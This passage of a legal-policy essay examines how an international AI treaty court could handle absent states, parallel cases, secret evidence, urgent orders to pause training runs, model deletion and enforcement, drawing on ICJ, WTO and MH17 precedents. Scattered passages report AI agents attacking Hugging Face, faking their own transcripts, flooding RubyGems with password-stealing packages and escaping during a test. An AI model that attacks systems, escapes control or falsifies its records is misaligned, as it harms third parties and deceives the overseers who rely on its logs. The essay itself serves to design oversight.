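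In its 1954 *Monetary Gold* judgment, the International Court of Justice declined to rule on Italy's claim to the gold because it would first have had to decide whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not consented to that. Under the rule from this judgment, a court cannot decide a case between two states if its decision depends on the legal responsibility of a third state that has not accepted its jurisdiction.

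The rule does not bar every claim against one state that acted jointly with others. Australia had administered the island of Nauru on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand, and Nauru sued it alone over land ruined by phosphate mining. Australia objected that the court would also be judging the other two. In 1992 the court let the case continue because it could examine Australia's obligations without first deciding whether Britain or New Zealand had broken theirs. According to the Commission, Australia then settled for the full amount of Nauru's claim, and the other two governments later agreed to contribute.

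In 1995, Portugal failed in a case against Australia at the International Court of Justice over Australia's treaty with Indonesia on oil and gas off East Timor. The court could not decide whether Australia had acted unlawfully without first deciding whether Indonesia's occupation of East Timor was lawful, and Indonesia had not accepted the court's jurisdiction.

Suppose State B has not accepted the AI court's jurisdiction. State D's claim that State A failed to inspect its developer could still go ahead, as Nauru's did, because State A's duty does not depend on whether State B did anything wrong. But suppose State B's security service had used the agent to attack State D, and State A had knowingly supplied the model for that purpose. A state that helps another is responsible only if the other state's act was unlawful, so the court would have to judge State B's conduct first. It could not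 do so because State B had not accepted its jurisdiction, and the claim against State A could not go ahead.

An absent state could also complicate the division of damages. If the treaty divides compensation according to fault, judges cannot set State A's share without assessing the fault of State B, the absent state. They can leave State B out of the judgment if State A is liable for the whole loss, which is a good reason for a treaty to make each responsible state fully liable to the victim. State A would fairly object that it might then pay for State B's wrongdoing and have no court in which to recover the money.

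Drafters can avoid much of the problem by giving each state duties that do not depend on another state's breach. For example, the treaty could forbid State A from exporting a model above a certain limit without checking who would use it. State D would then have to prove only that State A did not check. The rule on absent parties protects only states, so the developer's absence would not prevent State D from suing State A.

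An earlier advisory opinion may help too. In 2021 a special ITLOS chamber heard a boundary case between Mauritius and the Maldives. The Maldives argued that Britain, which claimed the Chagos Islands, was an indispensable party and was absent from the case. The chamber rejected this argument, partly because the International Court of Justice had advised in 2019 that Britain's separation of the islands from Mauritius was unlawful. State D could ask the treaty agency to seek a similar opinion, but judges might refuse to give one that amounted to a ruling on State B, as judges did in the Eastern Carelia case.

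### One airliner, several courts

On 17 July 2014 a Buk surface-to-air missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. No single court could decide who fired the missile, whether Russia was responsible, and what the families should receive, so the victims' families and governments went to several courts.

In November 2022 a Dutch criminal court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian in their absence over the MH17 crash, sentenced them to life in prison, and awarded the victims' relatives more than €16 million. Russia has refused to extradite its two nationals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025). The judges found that Russia had overall control of the separatist forces in the area, but Russia was not a defendant, so that finding did not bind it.

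Ukraine had meanwhile sued Russia at the International Court of Justice under a treaty against financing terrorism, partly over the supply of the missile. In January 2024 the court held that the treaty covered money and other financial assets but not weapons, so it never decided whether Russia was responsible for the attack.

Australia and the Netherlands used civil aviation law instead. In 2022 they took Russia to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a body of 36 governments that can decide disputes under the Chicago Convention. Russia withdrew from the case in 2024. On 12 May 2025 the Council found that Russia had broken the convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO (2025) described this as the Council's first decision on the merits of a dispute between members.

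On 9 July 2025, in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the MH17 deaths, for failing to investigate them properly and for the relatives' suffering. It left compensation for later. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, has since examined the court's approach to evidence and its findings on the MH17 investigation.

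Russia appealed the Council's decision to the International Court of Justice in September 2025. The Chicago Convention is the only treaty in force that provides for such appeals, according to Opinio Juris' *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* (2025). Russia challenged the decision "on all grounds" (AP, 2025) and argued that the convention does not apply in armed conflict. Article 89 of the convention preserves states' freedom of action in war, and *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026) considers whether that protection extends to an aggressor.

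The appeal was still pending in November 2026. Russia's foreign ministry said that the case had reached the merits and that the Council's decision was frozen, according to the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). The claim about the freeze fits the Chicago Convention, which suspends most Council decisions during an appeal. By then the disaster had cost the Dutch government more than €220 million, which it had not recovered from Russia, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch government’s MH17 costs rise to €220 million as Russia delays compensation* (2026).

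The aviation procedure would improve on the MIRI draft because members of the Council cannot vote in their own disputes and the losing state can appeal to judges. But an AI treaty should not automatically suspend every decision during an appeal. Otherwise, a government could appeal just to delay payment or keep a forbidden model running.

### Parallel cases and double recovery

The International Court of Justice might hold that the Chicago Convention did not apply to the attack on MH17. The European judgment would still stand, because it rests on a different treaty. The two decisions would not strictly contradict each other, but many people would read the later one as clearing Russia.

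International courts usually treat a second case as a repeat of the first only if it has the same parties, the same request and the same legal basis. Each MH17 case differed from the others in at least one of these. The hospitals' lawsuit against the developer and State D's case against State A would also differ, so both could continue.

Allowing both cases is reasonable, because a company's liability and a state's breach are different questions. But arguing the same breach by State A in two international courts would be wasteful for State D. Ireland did something similar in 2001, when it brought two arbitrations against Britain over a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. One tribunal suspended its case because EU law might give the EU's Court of Justice sole jurisdiction. In 2006 that court ruled that it had sole jurisdiction and that Ireland had broken EU law by taking the dispute to the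 tribunal.

An AI treaty could give the AI court sole jurisdiction over disputes between parties about the treaty's meaning, and leave human rights claims and criminal trials to other courts. Claimants should have to disclose every related case. The AI court could use another court's findings as evidence, but it should let a state challenge them if that state had no chance to do so in the earlier case.

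Payments need stricter rules than findings of responsibility. Suppose a national court orders the developer to pay $80 million of the $120 million loss, and the AI court holds State A liable for all of it. Under the Commission's approach, both awards can stand, but State D and its people cannot recover more than $120 million in total. If the developer pays its $80 million, State A owes only the remaining $40 million. If State A has already paid the full $120 million, the hospitals cannot collect again from the developer, but the treaty could let State A take over their claim.

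The space liability convention is stricter. It bars a state from claiming for damage if somebody is already seeking compensation for it in the launching state's courts. This prevents double recovery, but if an AI treaty copied the rule, State D would have to wait years for compensation while its hospitals sued the developer in State A. A shared register of losses and payments would be a better way to prevent double recovery. It should record each loss separately, because money for a dead patient's family does not compensate the hospital for a broken generator.

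More than one country may also claim for the same death. In July 1955 Bulgaria shot down an Israeli airliner, and Israel, Britain and the United States all sued it at the International Court of Justice. Israel told the court that the three governments were coordinating their claims, partly so that Bulgaria would not face double damages. The court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over Israel's case, and the other two then withdrew theirs. If a visitor from State E died in one of State D's hospitals, both governments might claim for the family, so the treaty should specify which goes first. The climate opinion already bars unaffected states from claiming reparation for themselves, though such a state could still ask State A to compensate State D.

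## Secret evidence, urgent orders and remedies

A claim over the blackout would depend largely on evidence that State D does not have. The developer holds the training logs and model weights, and State B controls access to the data centre. State D has intelligence reports, but they may be too secret to show to a foreign judge.

### Who must prove what

Normally the side that alleges a fact must prove it. State D would have to prove that the training run took place, how large it was and what State A failed to do about it. State A would have to prove the facts behind its defences, for example that the treaty agency had authorised the run.

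The ICJ has no single standard of proof, but it requires more certainty for graver accusations. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, it required "fully conclusive" evidence that Serbia had committed genocide, and a high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the charge, that Serbia had failed to prevent it. In the judgment against Myanmar in November 2026, the majority was "fully convinced" that the army had meant to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide. The six dissenters accepted that the army had committed serious abuses, but thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were also reasonable explanations for them.

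An AI court could vary the standard of proof in a similar way. If a state was accused of filing its register of chips late, proof that the breach was more likely than not would be enough. A finding that State A had secretly pursued superintelligence should require something close to certainty, since other governments might use it to justify sanctions or worse. But a high standard also favours a state that hides the evidence well.

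### When another state holds the evidence

Britain faced this difficulty after its destroyers struck mines off Albania. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer named Karel Kovacic, testified that he saw crews loading mines onto two Yugoslav minesweepers a few days before the explosions. The judges in the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) sent experts to the port to check his story and still found it insufficient. They treated what Kovacic had heard from others as mere allegation. They reasoned that so grave a charge "would require a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

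Britain won on a narrower point, that Albania must have known about the mines. The judges held that a state's control over its territory neither proves that it knew what happened there nor shifts the burden of proof. But that control often keeps the victim from getting direct proof, so the victim may rely more freely on inferences, as long as they leave no room for reasonable doubt.

The inference rested on two sets of facts. Albania had watched the strait closely enough to fire on passing ships, yet when it learned of the minefield it protested only about the British minesweepers. The nearest mine was also just 500 metres from the shore, and the court's experts calculated that laying the mines took at least two hours. On a moonless night the experts ran a blacked-out motor boat past a lookout post, and observers there saw and heard it. Judge Zoričić dissented, partly because nobody knew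 the date of the minelaying or the weather that night.

State D could build a similar case from chip deliveries, satellite pictures and electricity records, but the inference would be weaker. Laying mines is unambiguous, whereas a data centre drawing ten megawatts may be training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The records might show that State B knew the chips were in use, but not that it knew what they were being used for.

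The judges also asked Britain for the naval orders its ships had carried, known as XCU. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them. The court drew no adverse conclusion and looked instead at what the ships had done, noting that they had not opened fire even after two of them hit mines. In 2007 it was similarly lenient with Serbia, which had supplied minutes of its defence council with passages blacked out. This approach would work poorly for an AI court, because a training run involves little outward behaviour that judges could examine in place of the documents.

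How much a refusal proves depends on how often innocent states would refuse too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that State B hosted a forbidden run. A guilty state would withhold its logs 90% of the time, and an innocent one 30% of the time, to protect trade and military secrets. A refusal then raises the chance of guilt to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

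If the court had a secure way to examine logs, and innocent states therefore refused only 5% of the time, the same refusal would raise the probability of guilt to 82%. Good confidentiality rules would help State D as well as the state with the secrets. The treaty should expressly allow judges to infer guilt from a refusal, but only after they have offered to examine the logs securely.

State D might be tempted to hack into State B's data centre and copy the logs itself. Britain argued that it had swept the mines to secure the evidence before anyone could remove it. The International Court of Justice rejected this defence, observing that only the most powerful states could use such a right, but it still relied on the recovered mines to establish what had hit the destroyers. State D might likewise break the law by copying the logs and still use them to win its case.

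### Security exceptions

State B might instead argue that the treaty entitles it to keep the logs secret. The best-known rule of this kind is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. It also lets a government take action it "considers necessary" to protect those interests in certain situations, including war or another emergency in international relations.

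A WTO panel (2019) was the first to rule on this exception, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. From 2016, Russia stopped lorries and trains travelling from Ukraine to Kazakhstan from crossing its border with Ukraine. It made them go through Belarus instead and banned some goods altogether. Russia argued that once it had invoked its security interests, the panel could only note that it had done so.

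The panellists disagreed and divided the question into four steps:

1. The panel decides for itself whether there is a war or an emergency.
2. The government defines its own essential security interests, but in good faith, and it must describe them well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more detail it owes.
3. The measures must be plausible as a way of protecting those interests.
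4. If they are, the government alone decides whether they are necessary.

Russia won the WTO dispute even though it had said very little about its security interests. The panel found what it had said "minimally satisfactory" because the conflict with Ukraine made those interests obvious.

If State B rented its data centre to a commercial developer in peacetime, it would have to be much more specific, for instance by showing that the same servers held military files. But the third step is easy to pass. *Separating the political from the economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021) criticises the plausibility test as circular and would make it stricter. This criticism is stronger for AI, since almost any large training run is plausibly connected with national security. A treaty that copied Article XXI could exempt the systems it was meant to ban.

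The United States wants even less review. In March 2026 it proposed that WTO adjudicators should only record that a member had invoked its security interests, and called litigation on such matters "futile". *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) contrasts this with a document from the last weeks of the Biden administration, which would also have stopped adjudicators from reviewing the security decision but would have let the affected country seek a rebalancing of trade benefits.

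The older American idea would adapt well to AI. State B could keep its logs secret, and no judge would second-guess its reasons, but it would have to switch off the chips until the treaty agency could verify them some other way. A government with a real secret might accept the shutdown, which would also prevent a government from using secrecy to finish a forbidden run.

### Experts, closed hearings and official reports

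The *Corfu Channel* judges knew little about minelaying, so they appointed naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands as experts. When the officers' first report seemed inconclusive, the judges sent them to the site, where experts from both sides could watch the tests. The judges then sent the officers written questions, and both governments commented on the findings.

An AI court could follow the same procedure. Its experts could recalculate the FLOP from the logs. They could also repeat a short stretch of training from one saved copy of the model and check whether the result roughly matches the next, which would make false logs much harder to pass off. Independent experts would be hard to find, because most people who know how to train a frontier model have worked for one of a few companies or own shares in one. Experts should therefore disclose their employers and investments,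 and each side should be able to object to them.

Examining the evidence may expose secrets, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of the agreement they propose. The UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia faced a similar problem in 1997, when Croatia refused to hand over military documents. Its appeal judges held that national security did not entitle Croatia to refuse, but suggested that a single judge could read the documents in a closed session without a transcript and return the irrelevant ones. The model weights would seldom need to leave the data centre. The developer could give the court a hash, a short code computed from the weights, which experts could later use to check that nobody had altered them.

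Closed hearings are unfair to the side that is kept out. Britain and Canada partly remedy this in some security cases by appointing a lawyer with security clearance, who sees the secret material and argues for the excluded person. An AI court could do the same, give each side a written summary, and refuse to find a breach mainly on evidence that the accused state has not seen. It should also allow secrecy only for facts, not for legal arguments. The WTO panel in the Russian transit case declined to treat legal arguments as inherently confidential when the EU published its submissions.

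Inspection reports will often be the best evidence available. In the ICJ judgment against Myanmar, 24 of the 54 paragraphs on proof concern reports by outside investigators. In a 2005 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the court said it preferred evidence from people with direct knowledge, and gave special weight to testimony that experienced judges had tested by questioning. An inspector who counted the chips in State B should therefore be available to answer questions. The agency should keep the raw readings, attach State B's comments, and separate what its inspectors saw from what a government's intelligence service told them. Otherwise a rival's allegation could appear in the report as an independent finding.

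Reports from AI companies are weak in a different way, because the companies decide what to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* examines the duty to tell EU regulators about "serious incidents". The Act's definition covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, so a cyberattack by a model may fall outside it. The European Commission's guidelines interpret the definition more broadly but do not bind companies. OpenAI reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal passwords.

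Even an honest report may rest on false data. About 1,200 agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident, and LawAI notes that some of them faked their own transcripts. A court should therefore prefer logs that the agents could not have edited, such as the data centre's network records.

If State D could use an incident report to prove the developer's fault, developers would report less. Under the EU's code of practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests also protecting companies from penalties when they report incidents, as in aviation. An AI treaty could bar the use of a report as proof of fault but still let the court see the underlying logs. LawAI also recommends that California make developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years. An international court could need the evidence for longer, since The Gambia's case took seven years.

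### Stopping a training run with three weeks left

Suppose State D learns that State A's developer is three weeks from finishing a forbidden training run on 10,000 H100 chips. At half their rated speed, they would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, nine times the MIRI draft's limit. State D asks for provisional measures, which are binding orders to protect its rights until the final judgment. The ICJ did not settle that its own provisional measures are binding until 2001, when it ruled on the execution of Walter LaGrand.

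A court must first appear to have jurisdiction. After that, State D would have to satisfy four conditions.

- Plausibility: State D must have a plausible claim to the right it wants to protect. The treaty's training limit, together with power readings and an engineer's statement, should be enough.
- Link: the order must protect that right. Pausing the run would do so, but closing the developer's entire business would go too far.
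- Urgency: the harm must be likely to occur before the final judgment. The run would end years before then.
- Irreparable harm: a later judgment must be unable to repair the damage. This is where State A would fight hardest.

State A could cite Finland's case against Denmark. In 1991 Finland asked the ICJ to stop Denmark from building a bridge that would trap tall oil rigs in the Baltic Sea. The judges refused, because the bridge would not block the strait before the end of 1994 and they expected to decide the case by then. They added that they might later order Denmark to alter or dismantle the bridge. State A would say that its developer, like Denmark, was building at its own risk, and that the court could order deletion later.

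But a model, unlike a bridge, can be copied onto a portable drive. Once the model exists, an employee could steal it or it could escape, as OpenAI's agents did during a test. Pausing would cost little by comparison. Developers regularly save their progress, so the run could resume where it stopped. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour for each chip, leaving 10,000 chips idle for ten days would cost $4.8 million. The court should probably grant the order and also require the developer to preserve its logs.

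It might still come too late. The times below run from request to order.

| Case | Request | Order | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa v. Israel, request about Rafah (ICJ) | 10 May 2024 | 24 May 2024 | 14 |
| Ukraine v. Russia, Genocide Convention (ICJ) | 26 February 2022 | 16 March 2022 | 18 |
| South Africa v. Israel, first request (ICJ) | 29 December 2023 | 26 January 2024 | 28 |
| Ukraine v. Russia, detained naval vessels (ITLOS) | 16 April 2019 | 25 May 2019 | 39 |
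| The Gambia v. Myanmar (ICJ) | 11 November 2019 | 23 January 2020 | 73 |

If the court moved as quickly as it did in Ukraine's 2022 case, State A's developer would have done 86% of the remaining work before the order arrived, and at the pace of the first South African case it would have finished a week before the order. A court could also have much less than three weeks. The same cluster would take about 56 hours to complete a run that only just reached 10²⁴ FLOP, well within the five days the MIRI draft allows for clarification.

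Courts can move faster if they skip the hearing. The ICJ made its LaGrand order about a day after Germany asked for it, and the European Court of Human Rights took a day to order Russia not to attack civilian targets in Ukraine in 2022. Commercial arbitration has a standing procedure for emergencies. The arbitration institute in Stockholm aims to appoint an emergency arbitrator within 24 hours, and the arbitrator should decide within five days.

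An AI court could always keep one judge on duty who could pause a training run for up to 72 hours on written evidence alone. Three judges could then hear both sides and decide whether to extend the pause. Governments would be tempted to use these pauses to slow their rivals, so a state that requested one without reasonable grounds should pay for the time the chips sat idle. The duty judge would sometimes be wrong, but pausing a lawful run for three days would do much less harm than letting a forbidden one finish.

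### Final remedies and trained models

If State D wins, State A must stop any continuing breach and, if circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not happen again. It must also repair the injury. In a 1928 case about a German-owned factory that Poland had seized, the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that reparation must, as far as possible, wipe out all the consequences of the unlawful act. State A must first make restitution, which means restoring the earlier situation, unless that is impossible or the burden would be wildly out of proportion to the benefit. It must then pay compensation for whatever restitution cannot repair.

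Stopping a training run is simple. An assurance that the breach will not be repeated might be a new law or permanent access for the treaty agency to the developer's data centres. Restitution is harder because it means restoring the situation before the breach, when the model did not exist.

The obvious remedy is deletion, which national regulators have already ordered. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models built with users' photographs. A similar order against State A's developer would have to cover backups, fine-tuned versions and smaller models trained on the forbidden model's output. It could not remove what the engineers had learned, which might let them train the next model more cheaply.

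Deletion also destroys evidence, so sealing the model would be better until the judgment and any appeal are over. The agency could encrypt one copy of the weights and divide the key among several states, so that none could decrypt it alone. Safety researchers might then learn why the agent attacked the hospitals. But the states holding the key could later agree to use the model. If the model might be superintelligent, deletion seems safer once the court has finished with the evidence.

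Nobody could fully verify either remedy. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors could compare its records of uranium production with the uranium that remained, because uranium cannot be copied. They could not check model weights this way, because a developer can copy them without leaving a similar record. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

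Inspectors could look for the chips running the hidden model. But two H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, would be enough to run one copy, and the MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Those 16 could hold a model of more than 600 billion parameters. An order could still make cheating risky by giving inspectors the records of every large file transfer, letting them interview engineers in private, and protecting anyone who reported a hidden copy. These measures would reduce the chance that a copy survived, but the court should not certify that none had.

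Judges should supervise the order after the judgment. The ICJ gave Myanmar two years to report on the restitution it has made and the compensation it proposes, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, but State A's first report on deletion should be due within days. If a copy has already escaped, State D's only remedy would be compensation, divided by whatever rule on shares the treaty adopts.

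### When states ignore orders

On 16 March 2022 the ICJ voted thirteen to two to order Russia to immediately suspend the military operations it had begun in Ukraine three weeks earlier. Russia had not attended the hearing. Its government rejected the order the next day and continued the war.

Under the UN Charter, a state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers provisional orders, but Russia could veto any enforcement measure either way. The United States used its veto in this way after losing to Nicaragua. State D would face the same obstacle if State A were the United States or China. The 2022 order also lost its legal basis later, when the court held that it had no jurisdiction over whether the invasion was lawful.

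In trade law, a state can block a ruling by appealing it. In January 2026 a WTO panel found that American tax credits for clean energy broke trade rules by favouring domestic products. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) describes how the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases, so the ruling has no effect. The ICJ avoids that problem because its judgments are final, as Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) points out, but finality does not ensure compliance. Myanmar's government called the ICJ's November genocide judgment unfair and a "great disappointment", according to *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). In *The World Must Act to Deliver on the "World Court's" Rohingya Ruling*, a refugee's account from the courtroom, Tun Khin (2026) appeals to other states to enforce the judgment.

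Even without enforcement, the ICJ's wider record of compliance is better than these cases suggest. In a 2004 book, the lawyer Constanze Schulte found that states had mostly complied with the court's final judgments, though much less reliably with its provisional orders. In 1994 Libya withdrew its troops from a strip of desert that the court had awarded to Chad, and UN observers confirmed the withdrawal. Nicaragua paid Costa Rica about $379,000 in 2018 for damaging a wetland. In 2022 Uganda paid the first $65 million of the $325 million it owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Even Albania eventually settled, agreeing in 1992 to pay Britain $2 million.

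This evidence makes the court look somewhat more effective than it is, because many of its cases concern borders or modest sums, and both governments often wanted an answer. The provisional orders are more like an AI ban, since they require a government to stop something it badly wants to do, and states ignore these orders more often than the court's other decisions. The average compliance rate is also little reassurance, because a single government that defied the court could produce a superintelligence.

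A ruling can still change what governments do. Britain at first rejected the ICJ's non-binding 2019 opinion on the Chagos Islands, but in May 2025 it signed a treaty recognising Mauritius's sovereignty over them. Votes in the UN and worries about the future of the military base there also played a part. If the court ruled against State A, its trading partners could restrict exports to it with less fear of breaking the law, and investors and insurers might avoid its developer.

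Those effects would be too slow for a training run unless the treaty prepared them beforehand. It could require every other party to stop supplying a state with chips, spare parts and cloud computing once that state has disobeyed a pause order for 48 hours. The cutoff would be automatic, so State A could not block it in a vote. This would work well against most countries, because they import their AI chips. It would work less well against the United States or China, and a developer that already had all the chips it needed could still finish its run.
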